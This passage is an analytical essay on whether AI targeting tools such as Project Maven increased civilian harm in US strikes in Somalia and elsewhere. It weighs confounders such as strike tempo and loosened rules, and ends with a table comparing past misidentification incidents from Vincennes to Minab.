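Reconstructing a particular strike requires its records. When a military keeps those secret, outside researchers can only look for patterns across many strikes. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation by Airwars and The Intercept, did this for Somalia. It found that civilian harm rose after AI was introduced, and found no evidence that AI had reduced it.

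Katrina Manson reports in her book *Project Maven* that Maven's image-recognition software reached Baledogle, an airbase in Somalia used by American special forces, in December 2017. Outsiders can therefore compare strikes before and after that date. But the number of US strikes that Maven assisted remains classified, so they cannot tell which of the later strikes used Maven.

The pace of strikes also changed at about the time Maven arrived. The Nation's *Trump’s Killing Spree in Somalia Is Just One Assault* counts 48 American strikes in Somalia during Obama's eight years and 219 during Trump's first four, a rise from 6 a year to about 55. If the harm per strike had stayed the same, annual civilian harm would have risen about ninefold with or without Maven. Trump took office eleven months before Maven arrived, so the periods don't match exactly, but they show how large the effect of tempo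 could be.

A rise in harm per strike would be stronger evidence, because a faster tempo of strikes alone wouldn't explain it. It still wouldn't identify the cause. In March 2017 Trump loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia, which could have increased the harm from each strike. Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia* reports on an investigation, backed by Arab Reporters for Investigative Journalism, that linked civilian casualties in four countries to such rules. Forces may also have begun to attack different kinds of target, or monitors may have become better at recording deaths.

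The casualty counts are also small. The same investigation counted 216 civilians killed or wounded in Somalia between 2007 and May 2025, using the lowest estimates. That is about 12 a year, so one strike on a family home could raise a year's count enough to look like a trend.

These limits also apply to claims that Maven made strikes safer. Shabibi's finding of no evidence of reduced harm is easier to defend than the suggestion in the Intercept version's title, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, that AI use and the rise in deaths are connected. The Pentagon could test the connection by comparing strikes in which Maven supplied a detection with similar strikes in which it didn't, from the same months and under the same rules.

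Shabibi also recounts one strike in which Maven's role is known. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, the software detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Two men died, and a third, Barakat, lost an arm. He said they were farm workers on their way home. The military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. If he is right, the component correctly detected a vehicle, and the mistake was in deciding what its presence meant.

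### What the cases have in common

| Case | What was wrong | Could the people deciding see it? | Status of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes | Identification code on the wrong aircraft, altitude misreported | Yes, with effort, on small readouts | Official inquiry with tapes |
| Patriot, Tornado | "Missile" label, no identification reply | They saw the label, not its weak basis | Official inquiry, one cause only probable |
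| Gettysburg | Faulty IFF, jets shown as unknown | Other data pointed to friendly jets | Official inquiry, known mainly through press reports |
| Lavender | Possibly out-of-date or mistaken links to militants | Reportedly not checked | Anonymous insiders, denied by the army |
| Minab | Old classification of a school | Age warnings yes, the analyst's note apparently not | Leaks from an unpublished inquiry |

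In the Vincennes, Gettysburg and Minab cases, the information that would have corrected the error already existed when someone fired, whether in a small readout, in other data on the ship or in a separate database. Getting that information to the person deciding would have helped more than better sensors. The crew in the Tornado case is the exception, because their battery was cut off and the best remedy available to them was to wait.

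The cases differ more in how much time people had to decide than in the technology they used. The Patriot crew had about a minute, and the Vincennes captain had less than four. The school at Minab had been separate from the base for a decade, so the shortage of time there came from the pace of the campaign rather than the target.

The older systems also predate the use of machine learning in targeting. Aegis in 1988 and Patriot in 2003 followed rules that engineers had written, and published accounts attribute the Gettysburg shootdown to conventional radar, identification equipment and data links. These cases are good evidence that layers can keep correct information from a decision-maker, but a navy can't use them to estimate how often a trained classifier will mistake a winch for a gun mount, or to predict how an officer will respond to a summary written by a language model.

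The public record has also become thinner. The Pentagon released an unclassified version of Fogarty's report within seven weeks of the Vincennes shootdown, but its report on the school in Minab was still unpublished more than seven months after the event.
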